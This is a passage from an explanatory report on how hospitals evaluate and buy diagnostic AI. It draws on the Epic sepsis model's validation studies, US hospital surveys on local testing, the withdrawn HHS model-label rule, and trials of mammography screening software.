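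A clinician can check whether the decision summary on the FDA's website gives the number of test sites, the makes of equipment and the results for each. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may still have this information, and a hospital is in the best position to ask for it before signing a contract.

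## How do hospitals and health services decide what to buy?

A hospital can refuse to buy an AI tool until its maker shows how it performed at each test site, which the FDA generally does not require. Hospitals also weigh the price, the time a tool saves and whether it works with their existing software. National surveys show how many US hospitals test these tools on their own patients, but they don't cover whether results from other hospitals influenced the purchase.

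### A careful purchase, step by step

Hospitals follow different procedures, and many skip some of these steps. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and its radiologists ask for software that moves suspicious ones up the queue. Before looking at products, the hospital should find out at which stage its patients wait. In LungIMPACT, prioritisation cut the wait for a report by 13 hours but did not shorten the wait for a CT scan. A hospital short of CT appointments might do better to spend the money on those.

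Results from other hospitals matter most at the next step, when the vendor supplies its evidence. For each test site, the buyer needs the number of patients with and without the disease, the make of equipment, the threshold and the software version, so that it can look for the site most like its own. Good results from a hundred hospitals with Siemens machines would not have helped the Swiss screening sites that used Philips machines.

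Next, a committee reviews the proposal. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which oversees health software for the US government, asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive models. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), 66% named a committee or task force for such models, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one party. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends dividing the work, as banks do, among the staff who use a tool, a risk team that monitors it and auditors who check the results. A large hospital group has enough staff for this, but in a rural hospital with 20 beds the same person might have to do all three jobs.

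If the committee approves, the hospital can run the tool silently on its own patients. Confirming enough cancers to measure the tool's accuracy takes a long time, but a silent trial can reveal some problems within days. In Manchester, the chosen setting flagged about 22% of X-rays. Our hospital takes roughly 400 X-rays a week, enough to estimate the share flagged there to within about four percentage points. If the tool flags 35%, something differs from Manchester, and the hospital can look for the cause before the tool affects any patient. At that rate, the tool would mark 7,000 X-rays a year as suspicious instead of about 4,400, which might defeat the purpose of a priority queue.

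### What the contract can and cannot guarantee

The contract sets the price, the term and who is responsible if something goes wrong. It can also entitle the hospital to evidence about the tool. Kelly proposes that, before first use and with every update, the vendor supply a *model card*, a short document describing the model's intended patients, inputs and assumptions. The vendor would repeat its performance tests every year, and after any update or change in the patients, and the hospital would verify the results. If they fell well below those accepted at the start, the hospital could demand retraining or suspend the tool.

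This would stop a vendor from selling one version based on tests of another. Kelly asks for separate results by age, sex, ethnicity and type of disease, but a hospital would be wise to ask for them by site and make of scanner too. Kelly also describes the arrangement as a professional understanding that does not settle legal liability. US physicians ranked clear liability rules above every other regulatory step, so if a hospital's contract does not cover liability, its doctors may be reluctant to use what it has bought.

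Performance guarantees are hard to enforce when a hospital has few cases to check them against. Suppose the vendor promises a sensitivity of 90%, and the contract lets the hospital withdraw if the measured figure is below 85%. The hospital checks the first 40 confirmed cancers, which takes about ten weeks' worth of X-rays. If the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, there is still a 10% chance that it will miss seven or more of the 40 and breach the contract by chance. If its true sensitivity has dropped to 80%, there is a 29% chance that it will pass. Ten hospitals that used the same version and pooled their results would have 400 cancers, and both risks would fall below 1%. They would still have to check each hospital separately, because the tool could be failing at one of them even if the pooled figure was acceptable.

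Hospitals need to keep monitoring software after they buy it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on US policy, advises them to record every alert that staff override and every output they reverse. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether the programme will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. An override doesn't prove that the software was wrong, since reporters in LungIMPACT rejected some correct warnings, but tracking overrides is an easy way to notice a sudden rise, which signals that something has changed.

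Integrating a tool with existing systems can take longer than judging the evidence for it. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, the study of NHS imaging networks mentioned earlier, found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, about a third of the 66 hospital organisations involved were still not using their tools. One of the main obstacles was old and varied IT systems, a problem that a better validation study would not have solved.

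### How many hospitals test on their own patients?

A team led by Paige Nong analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in the journal *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. Both figures count only evaluations on local data, so they exclude hospitals that relied solely on the vendor's studies.

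When ONC repeated the survey in 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had tested all or most of them for bias, up from 44%. ONC also reports higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, but these include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. A further 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, so about 3% said that nobody had.

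The averages hide large differences. The table shows the 2024 figures. Its last three columns give the share of users that did each kind of check on all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
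| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading brand of records software | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another brand | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are falling further behind hospitals in groups in testing their models for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested most of their models fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, while it rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in groups.

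Hospitals are more likely to test their predictive models if they build them rather than buy them, or if they have higher profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that can build a model already has the data and statisticians to test one. But testing bought models matters more for patients, because a model built elsewhere is more likely to fail. Nong told McDill that rural and other poorly funded hospitals often buy products "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients. These hospitals would gain the most from published results from similar hospitals.

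The figures probably overstate the amount of local testing. The survey question was whether models had been evaluated with data from "your hospital or health system". If a group of 20 hospitals tested a model at its main teaching hospital, all 20 could truthfully answer yes, although 19 of them would be relying on external validation at one site. For-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, reported the same rate for accuracy and bias, 83%, which may mean that head offices answered for many hospitals at once. The survey also didn't cover how many patients a test included or what happened to models that performed badly. About half of hospitals responded.

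The results apply only loosely to diagnosis, because "predictive models" included software that forecasts missed appointments, and the survey covered only models that display their output in the hospital's electronic records. In a newer survey from 2025, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 73% of these hospitals got their image software entirely from sources other than the company that supplies their records system. An X-ray tool is therefore usually a separate purchase, and the hospital can ask for evidence before making it. The 2025 analysis has no figures on local testing. Use of predictive models was 69%, down from 71%, but the survey questions had changed, so the difference doesn't show that hospitals stopped using them.

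### The company that already supplies the records

For many other tools, hospitals may hardly make a separate decision. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models had some from the developer of their records software, according to ONC. These models already have access to patient data and show their results on a screen doctors use all day. Another developer whose model had better evidence would have to arrange this access, agree a contract and pass a security review.

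Richwine and colleagues compared hospitals that were alike in size, location, ownership and finances. Those that used records software from Epic, the market leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to have predictive models than those with other suppliers. Hospitals that belonged to a group were 24 points more likely to have them, and hospitals with operating margins in the top fifth were 13 points more likely. Hospitals that used AI from their records supplier had about 2.5 more kinds of AI than other hospitals. Hospitals that chose Epic may already have been more interested in technology, but the size of the differences suggests that convenience and money strongly influence which hospitals use AI.

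Convenience has a medical benefit, because doctors may ignore even an accurate tool if it requires a separate login. But it also makes a weak tool easy to switch on. A hospital that applies its full review only to new suppliers will give less scrutiny to models from its existing suppliers, which are the ones it is most likely to use.

### What would radiologists pay for?

A German choice experiment, *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022), estimated how much radiologists would pay for some of these features. The 114 participants, surveyed between September 2020 and March 2021, each made ten choices between two imaginary AI tools, with the option of taking neither. About 58% were self-employed in a practice, so many of them would have paid for such a tool themselves.

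The prices were €3, €6 or €9 for each scan the tool was used on. German public insurance paid about €65 for an outpatient CT scan, so the highest price would have taken 14% of the fee.

The value of an improvement is the difference between two coefficients divided by the effect of one euro. Saving 50% of the time had a coefficient of 0.395, saving 10% had one of −0.434, and each extra euro lowered a tool's appeal by 0.161:

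value of saving 50% of the time instead of 10% = (0.395 + 0.434) / 0.161 = about €5.2 per study

Von Wedel and Hagist report a lower figure for the 50% saving, €2.46, because they compare it with the average of the three levels on offer. The table shows differences between the worst and best levels. Its last column includes price when calculating relative importance, unlike the published percentages.

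| Feature | Worst → best level | Value per study | Importance as published | Importance with price included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 10% → 50% | €5.2 | 38% | 26% |
| Task | Shortening MRI scans → marking lesions in routine scans | €4.3 | 32% | 22% |
| Quality | Same as the radiologist → better | €3.0 | 22% | 15% |
| Supplier | Records or imaging software company → AI startup | €1.1 (not significant) | 8% | 6% |
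| Price | €9 → €3 | | | 31% |

Participants were willing to pay the most for time savings, but price mattered even more within the range offered. Those responsible for a budget were more sensitive to price than the others.

All the tools in the final experiment were at least as good as the radiologist using them, so the result doesn't show that radiologists care more about speed than about patients. The researchers had originally included tools that were worse than a radiologist, but dropped them because the experts they consulted avoided such tools whatever their other features. As with the Singapore survey of patients, the result shows what people want once they can take adequate accuracy for granted. Real buyers don't have that assurance, and the experiment did not include the number of test sites or any other kind of validation.

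Money also partly explains the preference. If a radiologist's time costs €120 an hour, a tool that costs €3 per study pays for itself if it saves 90 seconds. A tool that finds an extra cancer doesn't save a practice a comparable amount, and von Wedel and Hagist point out that German outpatient practices are paid by volume, with little reward for better quality. Where insurers pay this way, a vendor may sell more by proving that its product is fast than by testing it at ten more hospitals.

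The study's estimate of an 81% average probability of adopting a tool looks too high, because the formula leaves out the price and so treats the tool as free. With the price included, the same coefficients give an average tool a 72% chance of being chosen over no tool at €3 per imaging study, 62% at €6 and 50% at €9. Only 35% of the radiologists surveyed intended to invest in AI, and 46% were unsure. Nearly half already used some form of AI, and people interested in it were probably more likely to answer the survey.

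### A label that buyers are about to lose

A small hospital can't investigate every product, so several organisations have tried to put the evidence in a standard form. The most ambitious attempt was a rule that HHS (2023), the US health department, adopted in December 2023. From January 2025, companies whose certified records software offered predictive models had to give users 31 pieces of information about each model. These covered who had built and paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. The list included entries for tests on outside data, but the rule didn't require companies to run these tests, and a company that had none could mark the entries as unavailable.

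The government has now withdrawn the requirement through a rule published on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Companies will no longer have to display this information or show certifiers how they manage the risks of their models, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which also drops many unrelated requirements, so it doesn't show how much the labels cost.

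Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that producing them discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. When they proposed the change, they also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The first argument is plausible, since few doctors on a night shift have time to read 31 entries, and Kim and colleagues found that a longer description of MedAssist barely changed what physicians thought of it.

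Nonalgorithmic and some commenters on the proposal point out that the labels were most useful to the committees that choose tools and check them later, and that the doctor on the night shift was never the main reader. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the labels. The reference to the FDA is also unconvincing for models the FDA doesn't review, including many built into records software. Still, nobody seems to have measured how often committees used the labels in the two years they existed, so the loss may be smaller than the critics fear.

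Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 items into their contracts. A chain with 50 hospitals can probably insist on this, but an independent hospital has less bargaining power and is also the least likely to run its own tests of the model.

Voluntary labels remain, such as the model card template published by CHAI, the coalition that has proposed assurance laboratories. The template covers much the same ground as the federal list, but a company with poor results can leave the card blank or not produce one. Hospitals could counter this by treating a missing card as a sign of poor results.

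The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to set up formal oversight, ask vendors how they tested their products, check tools for bias, monitor them and report safety problems confidentially. It was voluntary when it appeared. If the commission made even part of it a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to follow it, but small hospitals would need help with the testing.

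### Should independent laboratories do the testing?

In December 2023, Nigam Shah, Michael Pencina and others proposed a national network of assurance laboratories in the journal *JAMA*. These laboratories would test a vendor's model on patient data the vendor had never seen and report the results to buyers. Shah and Pencina had just argued that hospitals should replace external validation with repeated local tests, so they evidently thought local testing needed outside support.

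Laboratories could avoid a great deal of duplicated work. If 500 hospitals each check the same tool on 100 cancers, they have to confirm 50,000 diagnoses in total, and none gets a precise estimate of the tool's accuracy. A laboratory with 200 cancers from each of ten varied hospitals has to confirm only 2,000, and it can estimate how much accuracy differs between sites. Vendors could not choose the hospital where their tool performs best, and a startup could get access to data it could not have negotiated for alone. The results might also impress patients, who valued the Mayo Clinic's certification as much as FDA approval in the American rash experiment.

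Critics object that most institutions with enough data to run a laboratory are large academic centres, whose patients may differ from those of a rural clinic. Some of these centres also develop or invest in AI, so they could end up judging their competitors. Critics also argue that if hospitals came to treat certification as compulsory, small companies would find it harder to afford than large ones, and that a certificate goes out of date when the vendor updates the model.

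Rules could deal with most of these problems by requiring a laboratory to declare its financial interests, include community hospitals, and test each major version. The more serious risk is that a hospital will skip its own silent trial because the product is certified. A laboratory can reduce this risk by publishing the result for each site instead of a single overall pass. A buyer who sees that sensitivity ranged from 70% to 94% across sites has an obvious reason to measure it at its own hospital.

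In the Stanford HAI article, Shah instead urges hospitals to insist on shared procedures and software for evaluating models locally. This suits hospitals that have data but lack expertise. A small hospital would still have few cancer cases to test a model on, whereas a laboratory could provide more.

### Bodies that judge or pay for many hospitals

Some decisions cover a whole country. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth their cost. Since 2022, it has made early assessments of promising products with limited evidence. It may recommend that hospitals use a product while collecting specified data, or use it only in research.

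NICE reached different conclusions on two kinds of X-ray software. In September 2023, it called for more research before the NHS used AI to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. Hospitals already using the software could continue if they evaluated it. In January 2025, NICE let urgent-care departments use four products for detecting fractures while further evidence was gathered. It judged that the software could help staff find more fractures without causing more wrong diagnoses.

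A hospital considering chest software in 2023 could have found many studies of accuracy, some from several sites. But NICE wanted to know whether the software would improve care for this group of NHS patients at a reasonable cost. Three years later, the LungIMPACT trial partly answered that question for one product, with disappointing results. Results from many hospitals can show that a tool is accurate enough to justify such a trial, but they are rarely sufficient for a body like NICE.

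Unlike a simple yes or no, conditional approval lets hospitals produce the missing evidence by using the product. If each hospital reports its own results, the NHS gets a multi-site study at little extra cost. But a product that performs worse than hoped is hard to withdraw once staff are used to it and hospitals have signed contracts. These early recommendations also don't oblige the NHS to pay for the product, so a hospital still needs the money. It also needs a system that can run the software.

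In the United States, payment depends partly on billing codes, which the American Medical Association maintains. A new service can get a temporary code, mainly so that insurers and researchers can track its use. A permanent code requires that the service have any FDA clearance it needs, that doctors across the country already use it, and that published studies support its effectiveness. The requirement for wide use is hard to meet because hospitals hesitate to buy a tool before insurers will pay for it. A code doesn't guarantee payment, since each insurer decides what it will cover.

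Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, can also pay hospitals extra for a new technology for a few years. In 2020, it agreed to pay up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that alerts specialists to a probable stroke. A technology usually had to improve care substantially to qualify, and this software qualified partly because it led to faster stroke treatment. From the same year, however, devices that the FDA had classed as breakthroughs could qualify without meeting that requirement. Neither route required testing in a minimum number of hospitals.

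Most diagnostic AI brings in no separate payment, so hospitals have to pay for it from their general budgets. This pushes American buyers, like the German radiologists, towards tools that save staff time or let the hospital treat more patients. An insurer that paid only for tools with published results from several sites could change vendors' priorities faster than advice to hospitals would. It would have to set its terms carefully, because paying per scan also rewards hospitals for using a tool on patients who don't need it.

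### Do better-tested tools sell better?

None of the surveys or experiments described here links a tool's published validation to actual purchases. The American surveys recorded which kinds of hospital use AI but not which products they considered and rejected. The German experiment recorded choices between products but did not include validation as a factor.

To test whether evidence affects purchasing, researchers could follow sales of a tool before and after an independent study found that it did badly at other hospitals, and compare them with sales of similar tools that nobody had studied. A correlation between sales and the number of sites at which each product had been tested would be harder to interpret. Popular products attract independent studies because so many hospitals use them, so the sales may have come first. Large companies can also afford both more trials and more salespeople.

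## Has evidence from many hospitals changed adoption?

Even without sales data, researchers can compare when hospitals adopted a tool with when results from many sites appeared. They can do this for the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool that comes with hospital records software, and for software that reads mammograms. An older kind of mammogram software spread across the United States after 1998, and a newer kind is now entering European screening programmes.

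### A warning built into the records system

Hospitals want to detect sepsis before it becomes obvious because early treatment saves lives. Epic's first sepsis model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from information already in a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

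By June 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the company's sepsis prediction model (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Epic's internal documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Customers could look up accuracy figures on a company website, but there was little independent evidence.

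That month, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, it produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%, and its positive predictive value was 12%. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the flagged sepsis cases, so there were about 38 stays with an alert for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

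Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and had set a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to "cast a wide net". It also pointed to the 183 patients the model might have caught, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold argument is weak because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and left the AUROC unchanged.

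The two sides defined sepsis differently, which better explains part of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and give little information about when it began. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a stricter definition.

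### The company changes the model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that used a different statistical method and the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it on patients. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* calls this advice a major shift.

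The Michigan study may not have prompted the changes, although they dealt with several of its criticisms. Epic says it started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022)). But the company had an interest in not seeming to have been forced into the change. Even if the date is right, the criticism could still have shaped the later work, which went on for more than a year after publication.

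### Nine hospitals and nine results

The first large comparison between hospitals came in 2023, when the first version was already being replaced. Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested that version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. They later supplied each hospital's results for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The table lists the hospitals from highest sepsis rate to lowest.

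| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A high sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUROC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, so the model may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

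The table's support for this depends largely on hospitals A and B. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without those two, which may differ from the others in some other way that nobody measured. They also had about 59% of the sepsis cases, so most of the patients who needed a warning were in the hospitals where the model did little better than chance.

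Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). A rough prediction interval, calculated from the 11 results as in the earlier example, runs from about 0.50 to 0.80, so a twelfth hospital could have found the model useless or fairly good. Even this range may be too narrow, because the 11 results come from only two organisations.

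The second Michigan result, from February 2024, suggests why the first version could look good in some tests. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. (Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes these figures as the percentage of high-risk patients correctly identified, but they are AUROCs.) The model took antibiotics into account, so it could give a high score to a patient a doctor already suspected of having sepsis. This resembles the pneumonia models that identified the hospital. The shortcut improves measured performance on stored data but doesn't help a doctor who wants an early warning.

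Epic answered that hospitals using the model had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and seeing 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. The 40-minute figure matches the result of a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, reported in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022). A randomised trial is better evidence of benefit than any AUROC, but this one took place in one department of one hospital, and Epic's software later turned out to do unusually well at MetroHealth.

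### Does the second version work better?

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Hospitals | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
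|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 1 | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1 | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 6 | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1 | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better at every site and varied less between sites than the first version, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The results also agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own three test sites.

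Sites still differ enough that a hospital like Michigan's would miss far more than 40% of its cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. With data from only four health systems, a prediction interval for the model's performance at a fifth would run from about 0.65 to the maximum of 1.

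The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

False alarms remain common. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each individual score does. The first figure is more relevant to deciding which patients need watching, and the second to deciding whether a nurse should act on the current score. The definition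 of sepsis makes a smaller difference. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also from 2026, reports AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94 across three definitions.

All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had adjusted the model to their own past data, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step. The alerts were live and may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as signs of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died.

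### What hospitals did

Some hospitals acted on their own experience with the sepsis alerts. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, early in the pandemic and more than a year before its researchers published their results. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off.

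But hospitals kept using the model. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations, over half of the total, were still using the first version, which had done badly in published tests, about three years after the better version became available. The total was at least 195 organisations, compared with 170 customers in 2021. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a large drop in use.

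Michigan was also slow to replace the first version, installing the second only in November 2024. All four health systems in the 2026 study relied on the first version for live alerts until they installed the second. The researchers could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital may think it riskier to switch off a warning system it uses every day than to keep it, even after its own staff have shown that the system performs poorly.

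The second version also spread before independent evidence from several health systems was available. The 731 hospitals had installed it by August 2025, before Wong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. This time, Epic had at least advised hospitals to train the model locally. Hospitals may also have tested it themselves, though the national surveys don't show how many tested this model.

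When Patel and colleagues' review appeared in March 2026, Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that the current sepsis model had done well in the four-system study (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Epic also said that the review's call for local validation matched its own advice. This is a fair defence of the second version, but it gives little reassurance to patients at the more than 100 organisations that were still using the first version in summer 2025.

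Epic's competitors have not obviously gained from this. Wong and colleagues note that higher AUROCs have been reported for several other sepsis models than for Epic's new version, but in different hospitals, so the comparison is uncertain.

### Computer-aided detection spreads before the evidence

In 1998, the FDA approved the first *computer-aided detection* (CAD) system for mammograms. The software marks suspicious spots, which the radiologist checks after reading the image. It went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, but even that review does not guarantee that a tool will help in ordinary use.

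Early results were promising. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, studied 12,860 mammograms at one centre in Texas. Radiologists read each mammogram without the software and then looked at the areas it had marked, which raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. This design could show that the software helped radiologists find more cancers, but could hardly show whether it also made them miss some, because a radiologist who expects help may look less carefully the first time and the study had no separate group reading without the software.

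Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) in the early 2000s. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The paper puts CAD's cost at more than $400 million a year.

The first large multi-site study appeared during this expansion. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that time. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4%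 to 84.0%, but chance could explain that difference, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

Lehman and colleagues addressed most of the objections that defenders of CAD could reasonably raise to the results from seven facilities: the small number of facilities, the radiologists' inexperience with the software, and its use on film, which digital images were about to replace. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower when they used it.

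Neither study was randomised, so the facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, a large benefit would have been hard to miss in more than 600,000 mammograms.

CAD remained in wide use despite these results. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (Keen, Keen and Keen, 2018) found it at about 92% of digital mammography facilities in 2016, almost the same share as in 2008. By then, the facilities had paid for the software, many insurers paid for its use, and radiologists who gave it up might have worried about being sued over a missed cancer that it would have marked. In 2017, Medicare stopped paying for CAD separately and included it in the fee for the mammogram. This removed the incentive to add CAD, but facilities that had already bought the software still had it.

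### New software, tested inside screening programmes

The newer AI gives each mammogram a risk score, which a programme can use to decide how many people should read the image. In Europe, where two radiologists usually read every mammogram, the AI's main attraction is saving work, whereas American clinics earned a fee for each use of CAD.

Some programmes adopted AI without waiting for a randomised trial. The Capital Region of Denmark introduced it in November 2021, with a single radiologist reading the mammograms that the software scored as low-risk. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. The share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, the share recalled for more tests fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and the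 reading workload fell by a third. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed to these improvements.

Weak evidence delayed adoption in the UK. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the available studies for the UK National Screening Committee. In the largest studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and the committee did not recommend AI for routine screening. Many screening readers surveyed a year earlier had been more enthusiastic.

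The strongest evidence so far comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk score and marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University, *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*). The first results covered about 80,000 women (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, 2023). With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

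Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is the number of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers, among all 105,934 women in the trial. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, and sensitivity was significantly higher with AI.

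ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is too strong, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial's aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. For a programme short of radiologists, this is enough to make AI attractive, since it gets equal or better results with far fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider introducing it.

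But MASAI is strong evidence about only one setting. It tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one region, and the Swiss results for Philips machines show how much such evidence can mislead a clinic with different equipment.

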